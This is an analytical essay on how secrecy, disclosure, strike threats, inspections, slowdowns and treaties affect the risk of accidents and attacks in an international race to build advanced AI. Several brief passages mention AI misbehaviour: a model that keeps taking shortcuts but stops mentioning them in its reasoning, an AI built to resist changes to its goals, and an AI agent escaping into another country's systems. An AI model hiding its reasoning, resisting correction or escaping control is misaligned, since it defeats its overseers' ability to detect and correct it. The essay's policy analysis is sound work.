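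Openness mainly attracts states that expect to have nothing alarming to show. Suppose a hidden project faces a 20% chance of attack, while an open one faces a 5% chance if inspectors see that it is harmless and a 60% chance if they see that it is close to the red line. Opening up is then safer if the state thinks there is less than about a 27% chance that its project will come close to the line. States with modest plans would let inspectors in, and a refusal would be some evidence of ambition, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. This works only if the rival reliably leaves harmless projects alone. If open projects faced a 25% chance of attack even when inspectors found them harmless, because they were easier to hit, every state would be safer hiding its project.

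The RAND critics have since moved towards protecting AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making it more resilient. Mazarr also prefers resilience, combined with mutual restraint, to threats of attack.

### Small secret groups

Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM for major powers and don't expect it to deter terrorists. A state can't threaten a group it hasn't found, and a small group may have no territory, economy or large data centre to lose. Once a state has found the group, it can arrest the members or take their computers, but this stops that group by force and doesn't deter others that remain hidden. To keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues would track advanced chips and protect the weights of powerful models from theft.

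A state could instead hold the host government responsible for secret projects, as states sometimes do with terrorism. The host would then have a reason to search for them, but it might not find them either. The same difficulty could arise inside a major power. A president might accept a limit on AI research because of a foreign threat, while a small team at a private company secretly continued the work on rented chips.

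## How secrecy changes the chance of building AI safely

A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its AI project. Secrecy affects how carefully the researchers can work, so it could make an accident more or less likely. Such an accident is one of the two fears that could lead a rival to attack.

### How secrecy could help

The main argument for secrecy is that it gives a project more time to make its AI safe. Bostrom considers a project that needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its AI is working. The project can stop and do that work if its nearest competitor is a year behind, but if several competitors are only weeks behind, stopping may let the least careful of them take the lead. Safety measures can also make an AI less useful. Only a project with a long lead could stay ahead while using a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

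Secrecy can lengthen a lead by slowing imitators. The best evidence of how much comes from the Manhattan Project, where secrecy failed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the project, cites the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. With their help it tested one in 1949, so better security might have gained the United States two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, isn't sure that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received.

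Secrecy might give an AI project only a limited advantage. If progress comes mainly from using more chips, a stolen idea won't help a follower much. If it comes from a single insight, a spy could fit most of what gives the project its lead into a few pages.

Secrecy can also keep dangerous methods from people who would misuse them. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years, as Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?*

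### How secrecy could hurt

Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders might correct this optimism. In a secret project, a researcher who thinks the managers are wrong can't ask an independent expert to settle the argument, so the managers may prevail because they are senior.

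Other projects also miss out on what a secretive project learns. For example, a developer might penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, and later find that the model still takes shortcuts but no longer mentions them. Publishing this finding would help other developers avoid the same mistake but give them little help in building a stronger model.

Sharing a safety result can backfire if fear of an accident is holding someone back. Belfield gives three reasons why Germany decided in 1942 against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. These were the time it would take, the shortage of materials and workers, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg's inability to rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. American physicists had a similar worry and calculated that such a disaster was very unlikely. Publishing a calculation like that in time would have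 removed one of Germany's reasons for holding back, though the other two might have been enough.

Outsiders who test a company's safety claims depend on its staff being free to talk to them. A company needs some rules against leaks, but employees who could be fired for breaking them may hesitate to tell an outside evaluator about a problem.

### A model of the race

Whether the leading AI project uses its lead to work safely depends partly on what it knows about its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

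Each team starts with a capability, a number drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor builds a working AI. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

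Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader can safely choose

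s = Δ/e

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

If the lead Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning would be worth no more to it than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win (half of 0.4). If e is 1, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 to deter the follower, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A longer lead reduces the danger. With e at 0.5, doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages aren't forecasts. They show how much a hostile follower can push a leader to reduce its safety, and how much a longer lead would help.

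Armstrong and colleagues compare this public-information case with a private-information case, in which each team knows only its own capability, and a no-information case, in which teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A larger µ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

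| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to this level of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies whose models already do a growing share of their research know much more, and it would be hard to return them to that ignorance.

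Whether private or public information is safer depends on µ and on enmity. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. With public information, any two teams that find they are close will cut corners, even if both are strong. Public information is therefore more dangerous when µ is 2, but it is safer when µ is 1 and enmity is moderate. Armstrong and colleagues call the harmful cases an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

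The number of teams also matters. With public information and both e and µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. A country's long lead over foreign rivals may therefore add little safety if several of its own companies are racing each other.

The private-information case also shows a weakness in the argument that secrecy gives the leading team more time to work on safety. A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* asked how a team would know it was the leader if every project was secret and nobody could spy. A team that doesn't know it is a year ahead won't feel able to spend six months on safety. Secrecy gives the leader that time only if the leader knows more about its competitors' progress than they know about its own.

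#### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If d is 0.2, the state that is ahead has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the original model.

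In the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information until m rises above about 6, when the order reverses. When luck plays a large part, two evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners, so both become much more careful if they know they are evenly matched. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly.

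Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should be open about their capabilities early in a race, when nobody knows which methods will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. An intelligence explosion might be a very decisive race, which would favour secrecy when a mistake could be worst. But the model covers only the temptation to cut corners. It leaves out the chance that outsiders who knew about the system would find an error, so it can't show that secrecy would be safer overall.

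Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both take less care. This strengthens the case for sharing safety methods, since the winner's safety would also depend on how careful the loser had been.

A longer lead may not always be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which a wide gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one if enmity between the rivals is high. A follower that is far behind may think extreme risks are its only chance of winning.

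### Races that looked closer than they were

A state can also be wrong about its position in the race. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, so it could choose full safety. If it believes its lead is only 0.1, it would choose safety of 0.2 under the same rule.

Belfield describes two American projects that rested on mistakes of this kind. Szilárd, who had kept the chain reaction secret, urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to support work on an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had decided against a crash programme. Albert Einstein, who signed the letter to Roosevelt, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German programme to deter and resigned. He did not tell his colleagues why, under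 threat of deportation.

Secret American estimates suggested that the Soviet Union might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about 40. The new estimate was classified above Top Secret, which Belfield thinks helped keep the myth of a "missile gap" alive. Soviet secrecy had made the earlier overestimate possible, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

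Secrecy wasn't the only reason these races continued. A reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information as Rotblat but stayed. The United States also kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had far fewer than it had feared. Once a government has spent heavily on a race, learning that its rival is behind may not be enough to make it stop.

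Belfield chose these cases as warnings and doesn't claim they are typical. American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb, expecting it to take a decade. Still, a government that mistakenly thinks a rival is close behind on AI may give up safety work it had time to do.

### Adding strikes to the race model

In the race model, a team can only race or let its competitor win. The commenter who asked how a secret leader would know its position also objected that a state might rationally attack if it believed the danger was real and suspected that someone else was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that rivals may attack to prevent a shift in power, but set that possibility aside to study accidents.

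Suppose the follower can strike, and that striking is worth 0.3 to it after subtracting its losses from the war. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, which can't be more than 1 − e, so if e is above 0.7, the follower prefers to strike however safe the leader's AI is. If e is 0.5, the follower's choice depends on the lead. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, so letting it win is worth Δ to the follower, up to a lead of 0.5. The follower strikes only if the lead is below 0.3. A longer lead makes this follower less likely to strike, because the leader can be more careful and the follower fears an accident too.

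That result is probably too hopeful. In the model, losing is equally bad however far ahead the winner is. If a long lead would let the winner disarm everyone else, e would rise with the lead. A lead long enough for careful work might then also be long enough to provoke an attack.

The leader would also change its behaviour. Suppose it is far enough ahead to choose full safety, but working at that pace gives the rival a 60% chance of destroying the project first. By cutting safety to 0.7 (a 70% chance that the finished AI is safe), the leader could finish sooner and reduce the rival's chance to 20%. If the leader values a safe AI at 1 and a destroyed project or an AI disaster at 0, full safety is worth 0.4 and hurrying is worth 0.56 (80% of 0.7). The leader therefore hurries, and the chance of an AI disaster rises from zero to 24% (80% of 30%).

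Successful secrecy could make the AI safer. If hiding the project reduced the chance of its destruction to 10% even at the slower pace, full safety would be worth 0.9 and the leader would have no reason to hurry. But if the rival discovered that something was hidden, it might attack on suspicion, and the leader would be under pressure to hurry without any outside check on its work.

A strike might also prevent an accident. In the earlier example with an 80% chance of disaster, ending the project for good would remove most of the danger from AI. But the strikes considered so far would mostly delay the project, and if it restarted in a bunker, it would probably be more secretive and hurried.

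### Secret from whom

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress better than it kept them from the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, its leaders gave avoiding domestic political oversight a higher priority than stopping spies. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut off its funding, or investigate him after the war. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees, but they passed along about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test.

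Soviet spies succeeded in penetrating the Manhattan Project partly for reasons particular to the time. Many leading scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, and the FBI and army intelligence, which shared responsibility for catching spies, were hostile to each other. AI companies have other weaknesses. For example, employees caught spying would face lower penalties than wartime spies did, so money may tempt more of them.

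In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer, because they will fear that the public will object, competitors will speed up or the project will be shut down. Only a few dozen people might then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that this group wrongly believes to be safe. If the AI were safe, the same few people would have unprecedented power.

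Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad for humanity, because it would lead to an intense race that someone would win by cutting corners or by using AI to seize power. He now thinks the race is largely happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret project even if the American public doesn't. He no longer thinks getting AGI to well-meaning people first is enough protection, because they would be tempted to abuse their power too.

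Kokotajlo proposes that the public should know what the latest systems can do, while the weights stay protected from terrorists. Companies would publish a safety case, an argument with evidence that their AI isn't endangering people, and let their employees criticise it without asking permission. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models used inside the companies. Kokotajlo thinks measures like these would multiply the brainpower spent on checking the models by 10 to 1,000, though he says he isn't confident in any particular set of policies.

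The argument for openness is weakest on how China would respond. China's spies might learn about a breakthrough late, or report it to officials who didn't believe them, whereas a public announcement would reach China's whole leadership at once. The announcement would do little harm if China were already racing as hard as it could. But Rendall and colleagues found little public sign that China was racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an announcement could start the race that Kokotajlo assumes is already under way.

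His case for more outside scrutiny doesn't depend on China in the same way. A project could give independent experts access without publicly announcing its abilities, though each additional person would make a leak more likely.

### What to disclose

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom considers separately the different things a project could reveal. He thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good if it doesn't give away too much else. That condition can be hard to meet. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research but also made chatbots much more useful.

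Openness about a project's goals and who controls its AI should help projects whose aims many people share. Competitors who expect to benefit from the winner's success also have less reason to cut corners. In the race model, this expectation would lower e, the enmity between teams.

Openness about capabilities helps society prepare and helps a government see when it might need to intervene, but it may also lead competitors to realize that they are close enough to win.

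Publishing source code and scientific methods could deprive the leader of its chance to pause, but Bostrom thinks early publication reduces that chance less, because the information would probably spread before the final stage anyway. A company could therefore publish its work now and stop publishing later. But others would know that it might stop, so its present openness wouldn't assure them of a share in advanced AI.

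A leader could also share selectively. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a particular technology.

The table applies these distinctions to accidents and attacks. The effects in the last column are inferences from what a rival might fear, and nobody has measured them.

| What to disclose | To whom | Likely effect on safety | Likely effect on the risk of attack |
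|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and accidents | Everyone, unless the details would make AI more capable | Better, because other projects can avoid known mistakes | Slightly lower, because rivals have less reason to fear an accident |
| The safety case | The public, with sensitive details for independent evaluators only | Better, because more people can find errors | Lower if the rival fears an accident, but higher if it fears domination by an obedient AI |
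| Goals and who controls the AI | The public and rival governments | Better if it reduces enmity | Lower if the rival believes it |
| Capabilities, early in the race | The public | Probably better, because states that know they are behind may stop racing | Lower if the project is less advanced than the rival feared |
| Capabilities, near decisive success | Independent evaluators and the project's own government; Kokotajlo would add the public | Mixed, because oversight improves but close competitors may cut corners | Possibly much higher if it confirms the rival's fears |
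| Monitored access to the latest model | Vetted outside researchers | Better, because more people can test it | Uncertain, because a leak could reassure or alarm the rival |
| Source code, training methods and weights | Nobody outside the project, except under a sharing agreement | Worse if published near the end, because the leader can't pause | Uncertain, because a rival that can catch up has less to fear from the leader but may start a dangerous project of its own |
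| Details of network security | Trusted security testers and the project's own government | Better with testers, but worse if published, because thieves could use them | Higher if the rival learns them, because sabotage becomes easier |

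## Ways to make a strike less likely

Disclosure won't calm a rival if the project is close to success. The leader then has to give the rival less to fear from that success, let the rival check what the project is doing, or slow down so the rival has time to adapt.

### Promising not to dominate

The United States could keep building powerful AI but commit never to use it to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The country would give up less this way than by forgoing superintelligence or deliberately keeping rivals level with it.

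The promise can prevent a strike even if the rival doesn't fully believe it. In the earlier illustration, attacking was worthwhile if the rival saw more than a 30% chance of a devastating loss. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70% chance that the project will bring decisive power and a 60% chance that the leader would then use that power against it. The chance of a devastating loss is then 42%, so the rival attacks. If reassurance lowers the 60% to 40%, the chance falls to 28% and the rival waits. If the rival expects to catch up within a few years, the promise only needs to hold until then.

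Patell and Guest describe two problems that weaken such promises. The power shift problem, a form of the commitment problem, is that penalties that matter to a country today may matter little once it has a decisive advantage. The type shift problem is that the country's aims may change, because new leaders take over or because the present ones become more ambitious when domination is within reach.

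A country can try to make its promise not to attack a rival believable by spending money to look peaceful, but an aggressive country may spend it just as readily. If an aggressive country would gain 100 from dominating its rival and spends 20 to look peaceful, it still comes out 80 ahead when it attacks later. A penalty for breaking the promise works better if it is at least 100, because both peaceful and aggressive countries would then make the promise and keep it. The rival wouldn't find out which kind it faced, but it wouldn't need to know. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, because voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary and other countries may no longer be able to.

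A country can face a larger penalty for breaking its word if it places valuable property in another country's hands. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a third country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But a country with decisive power might recapture the chips, or might by then be rich enough to afford losing them.

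Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make domination impossible rather than just discourage it, which they call foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States could build missiles that switch themselves off on entering a rival's airspace. These would reassure the rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and the rival could check that the United States wasn't also building ordinary missiles. Patell and Guest accept that such ideas are far outside current policy. Their more practical suggestions include giving Congress more control over first strikes and ending an exemption that lets the Pentagon tell only a few members about some secret weapons programmes. Even these could backfire, because a new rule about AI-designed weapons might lead a rival to think that such weapons were on the way.

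### An AI that refuses to help

Companies write specifications that describe how their AI should behave and train it to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. An AI that reliably followed this rule would refuse to help subjugate another country, whoever asked.

Chinese analysts could read the published specification and put thousands of test requests to the public model. If the model kept refusing, they would know that the version on sale usually follows the rule, but not what the American armed forces were using. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo this kind of training, so even an inspection of the military version would only show how it behaved that day. The analysts would also have to rule out secret models, which would require tracking a large part of the computing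 power in the United States.

A model that obeys a rule against planning disarming strikes could still contribute to one indirectly. It might help design better ocean sensors, which people could then use to find submarines, or help train a successor that lacks the rule. Developers could try to make each generation pass the rule on to the next, but they would then be building an AI that resists changes to its goals, and they may need to change those goals to prevent an accident.

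The rule is therefore weak evidence by itself. It would be somewhat stronger if the law required public notice before anyone removed it, audits afterwards, and tight limits on who could use an unrestricted version. Officials who wanted to break the promise secretly would then need more people to cooperate, any of whom might reveal the plan. The rival could also easily monitor whether the rule was still in force, though it might be alarmed if the rule were removed for an innocent reason.

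### Resilience

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather more intelligence about foreign AI, avoid falling far behind, and make its AI infrastructure and the rest of society harder to disrupt. Mazarr doesn't expect the pledges to be enough, because the two governments trust each other so little, but sees them as a basis for further steps.

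The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others. New scientific ideas still need testing and new weapons still need factories, so Mazarr expects no single moment when one country could dominate the other. That assumption looks less safe than it did when Mazarr wrote early in 2026. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. At that pace, governments might have less time to adjust, even though factories would still take time to build.

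Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, and would develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give its adversaries. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and it would be useful even if China reached AGI first or believed nothing the United States said.

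The two parts of the Rideout strategy restrain different countries. A resilient American AI industry lowers *s*, the chance that a Chinese strike would succeed. Better defences against Chinese AI weapons lower *L*, the loss the United States would fear from a Chinese breakthrough, so it has less reason to attack a Chinese project. That matters because Burdette and Demelash thought a country with a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack. Halving either *s* or *L* raises the threshold for attacking from 30% to 60%. If both countries adopted the whole strategy and each halved both quantities, the threshold would be 120%, so neither would have reason to attack.

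Resilience also helps against covert sabotage, which threats of retaliation deter poorly, as Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. But resilience takes years to build, and a rival might attack before then. Mazarr's version also includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which could undermine the reassurance Mazarr wants to offer. A Chinese analyst who saw American data centres moving underground might conclude that the United States was preparing to race. Spare transformers, backups and stronger network security would cause less alarm, because a country would want them whatever its plans.

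### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A rival has less to fear from the leader if it shares in the leader's progress. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager of the research group GovAI, models a race in which two countries make discoveries. Some discoveries turn out to harm both countries, and whichever country first develops a transformative AI gains at the other's expense. The leader can offer to share some of its research if the follower gives up one line of work.

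Paying the follower to stop work would often fail. Suppose the follower could still catch up if it resumed work within five years, but not later. The leader would have no reason to keep paying after that. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the follower keeps up and can always threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to honour the deal.

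When the reward for winning is high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is very far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get an offer, and one that is very close presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though alliances also helped keep the number low. Critics say the civilian aid spread weapons technology, and that criticism would be more serious for AI. A power station is quite different from a bomb, but research that makes an AI better at chemistry or programming may also bring the follower closer to the system it promised not to build.

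Neither side has to monitor the other perfectly for the bargain to hold. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can't profit from a discovery and keep it hidden, since any new product would reveal it. This safeguard is weaker now that AI companies use unreleased models for their own research, because they can benefit from a discovery for months without selling it. The bargain would be most fragile just before the leader reached transformative AI. A follower that thought the leader had stopped sharing would then have to decide quickly whether to race, attack or give in.

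### What inspectors would reveal

All these arrangements would be easier to trust if each side could inspect the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that states often refuse because an inspection thorough enough to show that a country is keeping an agreement may also reveal enough to help someone attack it. If no level of openness is both reassuring and safe, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

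Iraq's experience gives some reason for this fear. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the forces protecting Saddam Hussein.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 35% chance that a project is close to decisive success, and that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping it. If the rival fears a loss of 100 from that success, a strike is worth 17.5 to it, which is more than the 15 it expects to lose by striking. Inspectors then find less progress than the rival had feared, so it lowers its estimate to 25%. That alone would reduce the value of a strike to 12.5 and prevent the attack. But the inspectors also learn how the site gets its power and how its network is arranged, which raises a strike's chance of success to 70%. This brings the value of a strike back to 17.5, so the rival still has reason to attack.

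The trade-off is mildest for the least important facts. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are and how they are cooled, so counting the chips inside would be of little use to a missile planner, but it would also reveal little about the model. Training records and test results would be much more informative, but inspectors would need access to the same computers that a saboteur would want to reach. Searching for secret data centres would be the most intrusive kind of inspection, because inspectors would need permission to visit military bases and private factories.

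States could reduce the problem with sealed equipment that reports only whether a training run exceeds an agreed size. The host would worry that the equipment contained a spying device, and the rival would worry that the host had tampered with it, so both would have to help design it. The equipment would also not flag a smaller run that used a better method. States could also keep some of the chips in a third country, as Patell and Guest propose, so that inspectors would see less of the owner's territory.

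Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' volume that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI are often identical and are used throughout the economy. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, perhaps with special hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets. The cartel could help with AI-controlled weapons, but it wouldn't reassure a government that feared a company's general-purpose model, because the model would be civilian until an army used it.

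Governments can also exchange information about accidents without letting anyone inspect a data centre. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If an AI agent escaped and broke into the other country's systems, a prompt call would be more believable than an explanation offered after that country had found the agent, though it wouldn't prove that the break-in was an accident.

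### Slowing the leader down

In Powell's model, a state attacks when power shifts too fast for concessions to keep up, so a country leading in AI should be safer if it advances more slowly. In November 2026, two American AI companies published proposals that would slow AI development, though neither designed its proposal mainly to prevent an attack.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes that American law require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, perhaps by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

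If the law required companies to announce when each waiting period began, a foreign government would get some warning of each large advance. The evaluators could confirm that a company was waiting, but China would have to trust people chosen by Americans. The law wouldn't show what the US government meant to do with the finished AI, or whether it was running a secret project of its own.

The waits may also be too short to remove the motive for an attack. In the earlier example of Powell's condition, the leader's chance of winning a war rose by 0.4 in one year, and war destroyed a tenth of what was at stake. Concessions could keep the peace only if that rise took more than three and a half years. If the rise depended on three new models, each followed by a 75-day wait, it would take about 19 months, so the danger would remain.

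Amodei also opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep American export controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September essay, which called for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips. If American companies slow down a little while export controls slow China down a lot, the American lead may grow, and Beijing then has no reason to find the slowdown reassuring.

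The other proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. If a limit stopped AI short of decisive advantage, it could do more than a delay to calm a rival that fears domination. But a company could keep passing the limits by improving its safeguards, and safeguards that keep an AI obedient to its owner wouldn't protect a foreign country from that owner.

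A foreign government would also have trouble telling whether a company had reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, before the model's later training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests this on its own private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (lower is better), and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

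Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that companies' perplexity scores aren't comparable, because each tests its models on different code. Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains from later training. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904, but Anthropic's index of overall capability puts them at 127 and 142.5. A rival that knew only the perplexity scores would have seen no progress between them. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards later training, which may be more dangerous.

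Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more open race might be more stable than a slower one, because the main danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because it makes developers cut corners. A slowdown would be safest if governments used the time to learn about each other's projects, because staying ignorant for longer would give them more time to make a mistake.

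### Enforcing a treaty by force

Some people who want to stop the development of superintelligence would allow attacks on anyone who continues it. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was willing to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. MIRI's later draft agreement would make force a last resort, after milder measures such as sanctions.

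Under a treaty, a country would know in advance what might lead to an attack, whereas a government acting alone may decide in secret that a project has become too dangerous. The limits could also be much simpler, because inspectors would look for a forbidden number of chips or a forbidden training run instead of estimating how close a project was to superintelligence. If they found a violation early, other countries would have time to apply pressure before anyone used force.

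The violator might also have fewer allies to help it retaliate, and it might struggle to replace its chips if treaty members refused to sell it more. Suppose this halves the expected loss from attacking from 15 to 7.5 and raises the attack's chance of success from 50% to 70%. An attack is then worthwhile if the chance that the project is close to decisive success is above about 11%, compared with 30% for a country acting alone. This makes the threat more believable but also tempts members to attack on weaker evidence, so a treaty would need strict rules of proof.

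The risk of a strike also depends on who can order one. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would give an international body and every member state significant means to halt dangerous AI development anywhere. No single government could then protect a violator. But if ten states could each act alone, and each had a 2% chance of acting mistakenly in a given year, the chance of at least one mistake that year would be 18%. Requiring several states to agree would prevent many of these mistakes, but it could also let a violator's allies block a justified attack.

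The UN Charter overrides other treaties, so an AI treaty couldn't make it lawful for its members to bomb a country that never joined. They would face the same legal limits as a country acting alone.

A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about MAIM, thought Yudkowsky's proposal was fairly similar to MAIM's escalation ladder but didn't explain how countries would reach an agreement, track all the chips or detect violations. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky said little about the benefits of AI that countries would give up. MIRI has tried to answer some of these questions in its draft and its later work on monitoring.

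The treaty's other members can't do much about a violator with nuclear weapons. If the United States or China broke the treaty, a joint attack on its data centres could escalate just as an attack by a single country could. Force would be most practical against small countries without nuclear weapons, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence first.
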